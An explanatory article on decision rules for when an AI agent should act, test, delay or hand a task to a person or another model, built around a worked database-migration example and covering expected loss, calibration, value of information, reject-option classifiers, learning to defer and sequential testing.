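# When AI agents should act, wait or hand off a task under uncertainty

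## What the agent must choose between

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. It often lacks some fact that determines whether its next action is a good one. It can then act on what it believes, gather more evidence, delay the action, or hand off the decision or task to a person or another agent (the recipient). Many papers call handing off "deferring" or "escalating". Statisticians and economists studied the same choice long before such agents existed and worked out rules for it. These rules differ mostly in what the agent is assumed to know already.

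### A database migration

Suppose a company has told an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent has written a plan and believes with probability 0.7 that it is right. Migrating costs nothing if the plan is right, but costs 100 in damaged customer records if it is wrong. The agent can migrate now, or first do a test run on a copy of the database, which costs 2. It can delay, perhaps until the software's maker publishes a fix, and keep the option of migrating later. It can also hand off to a database engineer at a cost of 20. For simplicity, assume that the engineer always gets it right.

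Delaying is easy to confuse with gathering evidence. An agent that runs a test uses resources to get an observation, while an agent that delays acts later and may or may not learn something in the meantime. The harm from lateness varies so widely from case to case that the example leaves it out for now. An agent can also combine options, for instance by running the test and then handing off the task with the result attached.

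### Expected cost

An option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. Migrating now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30. Handing off has a loss of 20 whether or not the agent's plan is right. On these figures the agent should hand off, even though its plan has a 70% chance of being right.

Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss is the same as choosing the one with the highest expected utility, because loss is negative utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. She is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, so the agent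 only needs to know that a wrong migration is five times as bad as a hand-off, not the dollar price of damaged records.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

In this literature, a belief is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim given what it has observed. Bayes' rule updates that belief after a new observation, and is simplest to apply using odds. A belief of 0.7 that the plan is right means odds of 7 to 3. Suppose that right plans pass the test run 90% of the time and wrong plans 30% of the time. A pass is three times as likely if the plan is right, so it triples the odds to 7 to 1, a belief of 0.875. A failure is seven times as likely if the plan is wrong (70% against 10%), so it divides the original odds by seven, giving 1 to 3, a belief of 0.25.

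*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies the same rule to a small language model that decides, partway through an answer, whether to pass the question to a larger one. Each signal from the small model adds an amount to the logarithm of the odds that its answer will be correct. Adding the signals is valid only if they are independent once the truth is fixed. A second pass would raise the agent's odds from 7:1 to 21:1 if the second test were independent of the first in this sense. If the agent reruns the same script on the same copy, a second pass is certain after the first, so the agent's belief should stay at 0.875. Shaikh concedes that the signals of real models are correlated.

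### Calibration

An agent's beliefs are calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. For example, of a hundred plans to which it gives probability 0.7, about seventy turn out right. If the agent is poorly calibrated, the arithmetic above is misleading. An agent that gives probability 0.9 to plans that are right 70% of the time will calculate an expected loss of 10 from acting, so it will act. Its average loss will actually be 30, compared with 20 for handing off.

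DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured calibration in eight language models that predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic. To infer how accurate each model believed it was, they first told it how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often it handed off at each level of accuracy. They then withheld that information and found the level of accuracy that matched the model's new handoff rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The method assumes that a model treats its own unstated estimate as it treats an accuracy figure in the prompt, which the experiment can't confirm.

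An accurate average estimate can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated its accuracy at 80% on average by this measure, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But on particular types of case, its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low (among loan applications) to 27 points too high (among Wikipedia comments). An operator who checked only the average would have considered the model well calibrated and let it hand off many loan decisions it could have made itself.

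### What information is worth

The value of information is how much an observation is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting any loss from making the observation. Perfect information is the easiest case to compute. If the agent could learn for certain whether its plan is right, there is a 0.7 probability that it would find the plan right and migrate with no loss, and a 0.3 probability that it would find the plan wrong and hand off, with a loss of 20. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 = 6. Without the information, its best option has a loss of 20, so perfect information is worth 20 − 6 = 14.

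No test can be worth more than that. Howard made this point in *Information Value Theory* (1966) by imagining a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity. The most a decision maker would pay the clairvoyant is an upper bound on the worth of any real experiment about that quantity. If a vendor offers the agent a thorough audit of the plan for 15, the agent can decline without asking how good the audit is.

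The test run is far from perfectly accurate. It passes with probability 0.72 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3). After a pass, the agent's belief rises to 0.875 and migrating has an expected loss of 12.5, which is less than the loss of 20 from handing off. After a failure, the agent hands off. The average loss is 0.72 × 12.5 + 0.28 × 20 = 14.6, so the test is worth 5.4, or 3.4 after subtracting the 2 for running it. The agent can't expect the test to make it more confident, because its belief averaged over the two results is still 0.7. The gain comes entirely from being able to act differently depending on the result.

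Suppose a weaker check, which looks only at formatting, passes 95% of right plans and 90% of wrong ones. A pass moves the agent's belief that the plan is right to 0.71, and a failure moves it to 0.54. The agent would hand off in either case, so the check is worth nothing, even though its result is evidence about the plan.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general theorem that free evidence never makes an agent worse off in expectation if the agent then picks the best option for the result it sees. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that looks at the evidence first can pick the best option for each possible result, while an agent that decides without it must pick one option for all of them. The first agent could still pick that same option every time, so it does at least as well in expectation, and strictly better if some result might change its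 choice.

Skyrms notes that the proof assumes the agent is sure it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. The proof also assumes that the test doesn't change the thing it tests. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. An AI agent's test run would break the same assumption if it wrote to the live database by mistake.

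Good had several forerunners. Skyrms finds a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and another in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies one in a 1931 paper. Around 1960 the idea came into practical use in statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that judges a procedure by the losses from the decisions it leads to. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the usual definitions to books by Robert Schlaifer (1959) and by Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), and to Howard's work. Some of these definitions measure the gain in money, some in utility, and some as the most one should pay for the information. They agree for an agent that simply minimises expected loss.

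Information about the largest uncertainty isn't always worth the most. In Howard's example it is, but by a surprisingly large margin. A company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost of doing the work, which lies between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which lies between 0 and 2. The second range is only twice as wide as the first, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins. In *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, Matheson (1968) compared the value and cost of different ways to study the same problem. A prototype that would reveal the company's cost exactly was worth about $10,400 but cost $20,000. The best option was a rough simulation with three samples, for $1,450. An agent faces a similar choice when it decides whether more thinking is worth the computation.

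### Three kinds of ignorance

So far the agent has been unsure whether its plan is right, and tests can reduce that uncertainty. An agent may also be unsure what people want. For example, it may not know whether the company wants to keep the records of customers who left years ago, and running tests on a copy of the database won't settle that.

Software designers encountered this second kind early. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked on top of the Outlook email and calendar software. LookOut was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When a user opened a message, it estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

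LookOut chose among the three by expected utility. Filling in an appointment is best if the user wants one and worst if not. Asking first is a little worse than acting when the user wants the appointment, but much less annoying when the user doesn't. So LookOut left the user alone when the probability that they wanted an appointment was low, asked when it was middling and acted when it was high. The thresholds depended on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone deep in other work, so the program should then require a higher probability before it acts.

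LookOut also delayed its offers of help. Horvitz recorded how long users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message. He used this pattern to make LookOut wait until the user was likely to be ready. His paper explains the design at length but reports no measurement of whether users were better off with it.

The third kind of ignorance concerns the probabilities themselves. Suppose the agent has never migrated a database like this one and knows only that its plan is right with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The expected cost of acting is then somewhere between 10 and 40, so the agent cannot tell whether it is above or below 20. Expected utility theory requires a single probability for each outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise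 probabilities among the four major challenges to it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that even Good's theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories for them.

Many of the classical rules avoid this difficulty by assuming a known distribution, meaning that the agent knows the probabilities of its observations and payoffs. The example assumed that right plans pass the test run 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%. An environment is nonstationary if these probabilities change over time. Suppose an update to the database software adds tables that the test run doesn't cover, and wrong plans now pass 60% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the plan is right is then only 0.78, and the expected loss from migrating is about 22. An agent that still uses the old figures will put the probability at 0.875 and migrate when it should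 hand off.

### What every rule needs as input

Whatever rule an agent follows, someone has to supply the numbers.

| Input | In the example | Where an agent might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the plan is right | 0.7 | Results of similar past tasks; a tool with a known accuracy |
| Cost of an error | 100 | Its instructions; the user; records of past failures |
| Cost of a test | 2 | The price of computing time |
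| Cost of delay | Left open | Deadlines; data on how long people will wait |
| Cost of handing off | 20 | The recipient's time; the price of a larger model |
| Recipient's reliability | Always right | The recipient's record on similar tasks |

Deciding how bad each outcome would be is often the easier part. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju wrote into some of their prompts that a wrong answer is four times as bad as handing off. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace with their own.

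The belief is harder to obtain. A language model's raw signals, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, are a poor substitute because a model can be confidently wrong. Shaikh treats these signals only as evidence, and uses past runs with known outcomes to learn how often runs with each pattern of signals succeeded. This requires labelled runs that resemble the current task, which an agent working with an unusual database may not have.

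The recipient's reliability is the easiest input to forget. If the engineer gets 95% of such migrations right, the expected cost of handing off is 20 + 0.05 × 100 = 25. At 90% it is 30, and the agent might as well migrate on its own. In Shaikh's basic model, the recipient's probability of success is fixed, whatever the first agent has seen. This probably overstates the engineer's reliability, since a migration the agent can't handle is likely to be harder than average for the engineer too.

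## The cost threshold for handing off one decision

Suppose the agent has to decide now, without a test run. If it believes its plan is right with probability p, migrating has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 100. That is less than the 20 for handing off to a perfect engineer if p is above 0.8. For any pair of costs, the agent should act only if

p > 1 − (hand-off cost ÷ error cost).

The quotient is the cost ratio, 0.2 in the example. The two options are equally good at the threshold, a belief of 0.8. The agent hands off at 0.7 and migrates at 0.875, its belief after a passed test. If a wrong migration cost 400, the threshold would be 0.95. If it cost 25, the threshold would be 0.2, and the agent should migrate even with a plan that is probably wrong, because a mistake would cost little more than the engineer's time.

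Chow (1957) derived this rule for machines that read printed characters. He assumed that the statistics of the characters and the noise were known, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His machine computes a probability for each character and can also reject the input, which statisticians call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule for any number of possible answers. The input is rejected if the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less, where c is the cost ratio. If c is 0.2, an agent with three candidate plans at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would hand off, because 0.5 is below 0.8.

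In a second paper in 1970, Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. The threshold sets the probability of error for the cases a machine only just rejects, so each small tightening of the threshold removes a predictable number of errors. If an agent's probabilities are accurate, an operator could therefore estimate its error rate by counting its hand-offs at different thresholds, without knowing any right answers.

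The rule doesn't require a full set of accurate probabilities, though. At a cost ratio of 0.2, an agent only needs to know whether its belief is above 0.8, because it would make the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore avoid estimating probabilities. For each possible answer, they train a classifier to decide only whether that answer's probability is above 1 − c, and the system rejects the case if no answer is classified as above that threshold. Each classifier is tied to one cost ratio, so an engineer who changes the ratio has to retrain them all.

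### When nobody can state the costs

Chow's approach needs a hand-off cost, which a company may be unable to set if it can't say how many hours of an engineer's time equal one damaged customer record. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare it with two approaches that don't need this cost. The operator can set a maximum error rate for the cases the machine decides and have it decide as many as possible, or set a minimum share of cases for it to decide and have it make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy for both problems, as for Chow's, is to decide cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and hand off those above it. The machine may also have to choose at random whether to hand off a case exactly at the threshold.

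Suppose an agent has ten migrations to consider, and its belief that the plan is correct is 0.95 for four of them, 0.85 for three and 0.7 for the other three. If the operator wants at least seven done, the agent does the first seven and expects 0.65 errors, a rate of 9.3%. If the operator allows an error rate of 10%, the agent does the same seven and each of the other three with probability 1/12, which brings the expected rate to exactly 10%. Under either limit, the threshold depends on the mix of cases, so the agent has to know what other migrations are coming, whereas under Chow's rule it can judge each one alone. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that Chow's 1957 paper already covered a limit on the rate of rejections. Such a limit suits a company whose bottleneck is how many cases its staff can process.

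Errors in the probabilities matter more than the choice among these formulations. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would suit a model such as GPT-5-mini, whose estimates of its own accuracy were too low on some types of case and too high on others, but setting them requires past results for each type. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule treats a belief of 0.7 the same way in both, although the figure is much less reliable when the agent has never seen such a database.

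### A recipient who can be wrong

So far the engineer has been perfect. If she is right with probability q, handing off has an expected loss of 20 + (1 − q) × 100. Setting this against the loss from migrating, (1 − p) × 100, gives a new rule. The agent should act only if

p > q − (hand-off cost ÷ error cost).

With q = 0.95 the threshold is 0.75, so an agent at 0.7 still hands off. With q = 0.88 the threshold falls to 0.68. Handing off now has an expected loss of 32, compared with 30 for migrating, so the agent should migrate. Chow's rule is the special case with q = 1.

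An agent should therefore hand off only when the recipient would do better by more than the hand-off costs, and low confidence alone doesn't establish that. An agent at 0.4 should go ahead if the engineer would be right only 55% of the time, because the threshold is then 0.35. But even an agent at 0.95 should hand off if a perfect engineer is available for a fee of 2, since that raises the threshold to 0.98.

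The q in this formula is the engineer's chance of being right on the case at hand, which can differ from her average record. Suppose that 80% of migrations are routine, and that she gets 97.5% of those right and 85% of the unusual ones. Her overall record is 95%, which would give a threshold of 0.75. The correct thresholds are 0.775 for routine migrations and 0.65 for unusual ones. An agent with a belief of 0.7 about an unusual migration should do it itself, but would wrongly hand it off if it used the 0.75 threshold.

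Her mistakes may also do less damage than the agent's. If she usually notices a failed migration early and restores most of the records, the loss from her error might be 60. Handing off then has an expected loss of 20 + 0.12 × 60 = 27.2 even at q = 0.88, so the agent should hand off after all.

### Learning to defer

The agent still needs values for p and q. In learning to defer, a designer trains a classifier and a hand-off rule together on past cases. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) credits the first version to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), who replaced the constant cost of rejection with one that depends on the human expert's decision.

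Each training example has three parts: the input x, the correct answer y and the recipient's answer m. The classifier h gives an answer h(x). The hand-off rule r gives 1 to hand off and 0 to let the classifier decide. The combined loss is

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ],

where E is the average over cases and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. On each case the system answers for one mistake at most, either the classifier's or the recipient's, depending on who decided.

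Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the classifier and hand-off rule that minimise this loss. The classifier picks the most probable answer, and the rule hands off if, given x, the recipient is at least as likely to be right as that answer. This rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no rule can do better when the true probabilities are known. It matches the threshold for a fallible recipient when the hand-off cost is zero. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a cost c(x) for each hand-off, which the rule subtracts from the recipient's probability of being right. With a cost of 0.2 errors, the threshold is again q − 0.2.

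A designer could train the classifier first, train a second model to predict whether the recipient will be right, and hand off when the recipient's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. That would work with unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent anything, but a limited classifier does better if its training accounts for which cases the recipient will take. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases, a classifier that can only draw a straight line, and a recipient who is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, its line has to serve both groups and probably doesn't separate the classes in either. Training it jointly with the hand-off rule lets it ignore the larger group and fit the smaller one well.

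### The softmax surrogate

Designers train on a smooth substitute for the combined loss, called a surrogate, because they can't train on the combined loss directly. Training moves a network's parameters in small steps down the slope of the loss, but the combined loss only counts mistakes. Most small steps change no decision, so the slope is zero, and the loss jumps when a step does change one. A surrogate is consistent if the functions that minimise it also make the decisions that minimise the combined loss.

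Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats handing off as one more possible answer. The network gives a score to each ordinary answer and one to handing off. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Write s(y) for the share of the correct answer. The loss on one example is

−log s(y) − 1{m = y} · log s(hand off).

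The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It is large when the correct answer has a small share, so reducing it raises that answer's score. The second term applies only if the recipient was right on this example, and reducing it raises the score for handing off. Because the shares add up to 1, raising s(y) when the recipient was wrong takes share away from handing off. When the recipient was right, increasing the share in one term leaves less of the total for the other.

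Averaging the loss over many similar cases shows where the shares settle. Each answer's log term is weighted by the answer's probability, and the hand-off term is weighted by q. The weights add up to 1 + q, and the average loss is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight. For example, if the agent must choose between two plans with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the engineer picks the right one with probability q = 0.95, the plans' shares are 0.7/1.95 = 0.36 and 0.3/1.95 = 0.15, and the hand-off share is 0.95/1.95 = 0.49. Handing off has the largest share, so the system hands off, as the Bayes-optimal rule requires when a hand-off carries no extra penalty.

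For other costs, Mozannar and Sontag weight each option's log term by the highest cost of any option on the same example minus that option's own cost. If the fee is 0.2 errors and the engineer got the example right, the correct plan has a weight of 1 and handing off has a weight of 0.8.

They also multiplied the first term by a number α on examples the recipient got right. When α is below 1, training puts less weight on cases the classifier could hand off. In 200 simulated problems of the two-group kind, joint training with α = 0 was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. With α at 0.5 or 1, it was only as accurate as separate training. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the surrogate is consistent only at α = 1, so the gain in this test came from a setting without the theoretical guarantee.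 The two results don't conflict, because consistency concerns models that can represent any function, which a linear model can't do.

The gains were smaller on photographs. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat separate training by about 1 percentage point on average, but in one setting with only 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1% compared with 62.3% for separate training. They attribute part of this gain to needing one network instead of two.

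Another of their experiments used real human answers for the CIFAR-10 images. A typical annotator was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3% of images and handed off 48% of them, while the separately trained one was right on 95.1% and handed off 21%. The experiment assigned no cost to handing off. At the migration example's cost ratio of 0.2, the combined cost of errors and hand-offs would equal 13.4 errors per 100 images for the first system and 9.0 for the second. The more accurate system is better only if a hand-off costs less than about 4% as much as an error. Including a hand-off cost in the training loss would presumably reduce the hand-offs, but the comparison shows that accuracy is a poor measure of these systems when it leaves out the cost of the recipient.

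A system can also be accurate overall but make worse decisions for one group. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to flag hateful or offensive tweets and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. Combining the two through separate training raised the gap to 0.449, higher than for either alone. Their joint method did not produce a significantly smaller gap.

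### Estimating how often the recipient is right

The surrogate's shares can lead to the right decision and still give a poor estimate of q, the probability that the engineer is right. At the surrogate's minimum, the share for handing off is q/(1 + q), so the designer can recover q by dividing that share by one minus the share. A share of 0.487, for example, gives a q of 0.95. A perfect recipient should have a share of exactly one half, and any larger share implies a probability greater than 1, as when a share of 0.6 gives a q of 1.5.

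Verma and Nalisnick trained the softmax version on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images. When they capped these estimates at 1, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points. Using the share itself as the estimate gave gaps above 30 points.

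If hand-offs are free, the decision depends only on which score is highest, and such errors may do no harm. They matter once the fee can change after training, because the agent then needs the value of q to find its threshold. Suppose the engineer is right 88% of the time and the system estimates 95%. The agent will use a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.68, so at a belief of 0.7 it will hand off a migration it should do itself. People who rely on the system will also be misinformed about the risk.

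Verma and Nalisnick's one-vs-all version keeps the same scores but turns each into a separate yes-or-no question. For each possible answer, the question is whether it is correct, and for handing off it is whether the recipient is right. With the logistic loss φ(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)), the loss on one example is the sum of

- φ(g) for the score of the correct answer,
- φ(−g) for the score of every wrong answer, and
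- φ(g) for the hand-off score if the recipient was right, or φ(−g) if not.

The estimate of q is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the hand-off score, so the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. The hand-off score no longer shares a fixed total with the other scores, so a high q doesn't depend on a delicate balance at one half. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the average gap fell to 3.01 points. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this surrogate is also consistent, and it was about as accurate as the softmax version or better in tasks that included classifying galaxies and diagnosing skin lesions. However, the probabilities of the ordinary answers need not add up to 1, so only the top answer's probability is usable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that the method may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

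### Several recipients

An agent can often hand a task to more than one recipient. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extends both surrogates to this case by adding one hand-off score per recipient. When hand-offs are free, the best rule is to choose whoever is most likely to be right, including the classifier. Mao and colleagues let the fee and the cost of error vary by recipient, so the most accurate recipient may be a poor choice. For the migration, with an error cost of 100 throughout, the options might look like this:

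| Who does it | Probability of being right | Fee | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.70 | 0 | 30 |
| A larger language model | 0.85 | 3 | 18 |
| The database engineer | 0.95 | 20 | 25 |
| An outside consultant | 0.99 | 40 | 41 |

The agent should hand off to the larger model. The consultant makes the fewest mistakes but is the worst option of the four.

The calibration problem gets worse with more recipients. In the softmax version, the estimate for one recipient is its share divided by one minus the sum of all recipients' shares, so an error in one share distorts the estimates for the others. Suppose two recipients are each right 80% of the time, which makes the correct share for each 0.31. If the first one's share rises to 0.40 and the ordinary answers' shares fall by the same amount, the estimate for the second rises from 0.80 to 1.05, although its share and accuracy haven't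 changed. The one-vs-all version avoids this by estimating each recipient separately, though Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two versions in practice.

When asking more people takes almost no extra effort, for example when the agent can message three engineers at once, Verma and colleagues propose combining the answers of several recipients. They choose the group with conformal inference, a technique that uses held-out cases to determine how large a set must be to reach a stated level of confidence.

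Consistency guarantees the right decisions only when training reaches the surrogate's exact minimum and the model can represent any function. Mao and colleagues prove a more practical bound on the extra loss from decisions, which depends on how far training falls short. For the softmax version, the bound is √2 × (number of recipients + 1) × √ε, where ε is the shortfall, provided that the family of models contains a best possible one. With two recipients and a shortfall of 0.0001, the extra error rate is at most 4.2 percentage points. The bound grows with each recipient, and halving it requires cutting the shortfall to a quarter.

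### What the training assumes

Learning to defer requires a record of what the recipient decided on the training cases. Few companies have an engineer's answer for thousands of migrations that software could have handled. In their experiment on human annotators, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 of the 55,000 available images, so they trained a model on those 5,000 to predict when the annotator would err and used its predictions for the rest. More recent methods need fewer answers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method by DeSalvo and colleagues that consults only some of the recipients on each training example, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) deals with recipients who have few recorded decisions. Once the system is running, it gets the recipient's results only on cases it hands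 off, so if it wrongly rates the engineer as unreliable, it may hand off too few cases to correct the mistake.

The basic versions also assume that handing off has a fixed cost, which is the easiest assumption to drop. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) shows that Chow's rule works just as well when the cost varies from case to case, as long as the agent knows the cost before it decides. If a mistake costs 100, an engineer who charges 20 by day and 50 at night gives confidence thresholds of 0.8 by day and 0.5 at night.

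The threshold rule also assumes that cases are independent and that handing one off leaves the recipient unchanged. Suppose the agent has two migrations today, with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3, and the engineer is right 95% of the time on her first job and 80% on her second. Judging each case alone, the agent hands off both. The first has an expected loss of 25 and the second 40, for a total of 65. If the agent does the first migration itself (30) and gives her the second while she is fresh (25), the total is 55. The threshold rule fails here because it ignores how the first hand-off makes the engineer less accurate on the second.

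*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds this effect into the training. The system counts the cases it has handed off and learns a policy for a whole session. The simulated expert improves a little at first and then tires. In one setting, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%. At a cost ratio of 0.2, the single-decision threshold would move from 0.7 up to 0.8 and then down towards 0.5.

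Zhang and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the number of hand-offs instead of assigning a cost to each one. During training, a penalty grows whenever the system exceeds the upper limit, so training in effect finds the hand-off cost that keeps the system within that limit. On four image datasets, they report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same share of hand-offs. But the fatigue curves are simulated, and the simulation assumes that only handed-off cases cause fatigue and that the expert never recovers within a session. The policy has not yet been shown to help with real people who are tired.

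Other 2026 papers drop related assumptions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers congested experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cover recipients who change over time.

All these methods hand off a whole case or none of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a case merit human review. The test used about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, a selection rule chose some aspects for a human to rate, and a second model predicted the paper's final review score from all the ratings. With 20–30% of the human ratings, the predictions were about as good as with all of them.

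Tan and colleagues' rule is easiest to understand when the final score is a weighted sum of the aspects. A human rating of an aspect is then worth more if the aspect has a large weight and if the rating is hard to predict from the language model's. If the unpredictable parts of the human ratings are uncorrelated across aspects, the gain is the square of the weight times the remaining variance. An aspect with a weight of 3 and a remaining variance of 1 has a gain of 9, and one with a weight of 1 and a remaining variance of 4 has a gain of 4. The human should rate the first, even though the language model is less reliable on the second. As in the migration, the agent's doubt matters only as far as the recipient can improve the outcome. However, Tan and colleagues treat human ratings as the truth, so their recipient is perfect by definition. The final score they predict is also a judgement by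 human reviewers.

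## How long to gather evidence before acting or handing off

An agent can use a cost threshold to decide what to do given its current belief. If it can run tests, it must also decide when to stop. Each test uses time or other resources, and its result may make another test more or less worthwhile. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

The state of such a problem is everything the agent needs to compare its options. In the migration, the state is the agent's belief and the number of tests it can still run. An observation is the result of a test, and it moves the agent to a new state. Continuing adds a loss, here 2 per test. Stopping adds a loss that depends on the state, here the smaller of the expected losses from migrating and from handing off.

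Write V(b, n) for the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve with belief b and n tests left. With no tests left,

V(b, 0) = min{ 100 × (1 − b), 20 }.

With tests left, the agent has a third option:

V(b, n) = min{ 100 × (1 − b), 20, 2 + E[V(b′, n − 1)] },

where b′ is the belief after the next result and E averages over the possible results. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It defines the value of testing by the value of choices the agent hasn't made yet, so the agent solves it from the end. It works out V for zero tests left, uses that to find V for one test left, and so on. This procedure is backward induction. It requires a known probability for every result, which the secretary problem, a famous stopping puzzle about hiring, supplies by having the candidates arrive in random order.

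### Two tests before a migration

Suppose each test gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whether the plan is right or wrong, and that different tests are independent once the truth is fixed. A pass then multiplies the odds that the plan is right by four and a failure divides them by four, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged. If the agent's belief that the plan is right starts at 0.7, one pass raises it to 0.903 and one failure lowers it to 0.368.

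Suppose the agent can run only one test. The test passes with probability 0.62, and the agent then migrates with an expected loss of 9.68. It fails with probability 0.38, and the agent then hands off with a loss of 20. Running the test adds a loss of 2, so the total expected loss is 2 + 0.62 × 9.68 + 0.38 × 20 = 15.6. The expected loss is 20 for handing off immediately and 30 for migrating immediately, so the test is worth running.

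If the agent can run up to two tests, backward induction gives these expected losses:

| State | Migrate | Hand off | Run a test | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test passed, one left | 9.7 | 20 | 9.1 | Test again |
| First test failed, one left | 63.2 | 20 | 22 | Hand off |
| No test run, two left | 30 | 20 | 15.24 | Test |

If the first test fails, passing a second would only bring the belief back to 0.7, where the agent would hand off anyway. The second test would therefore cost 2 with no chance of changing the decision. If the first test passes, a second test can change the decision. Another pass raises the belief to 0.974 and the agent goes ahead with the migration, while a failure leads it to hand off.

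Allowing a second test reduces the expected loss by only 0.36, from 15.6 to 15.24. Always running both tests would give an expected loss of 16.0, which is worse than running just one, so the second test helps only because the agent can skip it after a failure.

Without the cap of two tests, testing again after a failure becomes slightly better than handing off, with an expected loss of 19.5 rather than 20. This is because a pass would return the belief to 0.7, and the agent could then keep testing. The best plan without a cap is to test until passes outnumber failures by two and then migrate, or until failures outnumber passes by two and then hand off. Its expected loss is 14.1.

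### Wald's sequential test

That plan is an example of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. It decides between two hypotheses, here that the plan is right and that it is wrong. After each observation x, the agent adds

log [ P(x if right) ÷ P(x if wrong) ]

to a running total, the log-likelihood ratio. With the 80% tests, a pass adds log 4, or about 1.39, and a failure subtracts the same amount. The agent continues while the total is between two boundaries and stops when it reaches either one. In the migration, the boundaries are −2.77 and 2.77, the equivalent of two net failures and two net passes.

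Wald chose the boundaries from the error rates a user is willing to accept. If α is the chance of migrating when the plan is wrong, and β is the chance of handing off when it is right, the upper boundary is log((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is log(β/(1 − α)). The upper formula holds because any run of results that ends with two net passes is 16 times as likely with a right plan as with a wrong one, so the total chance of ending there is also 16 times as high. That gives 1 − β = 16α. The same argument at the lower boundary gives 1 − α = 16β, so α = β = 1/17, or 5.9%. These formulas are exact here because the total moves in equal steps and lands on the boundary. In most applications it overshoots a little, so they are approximations.

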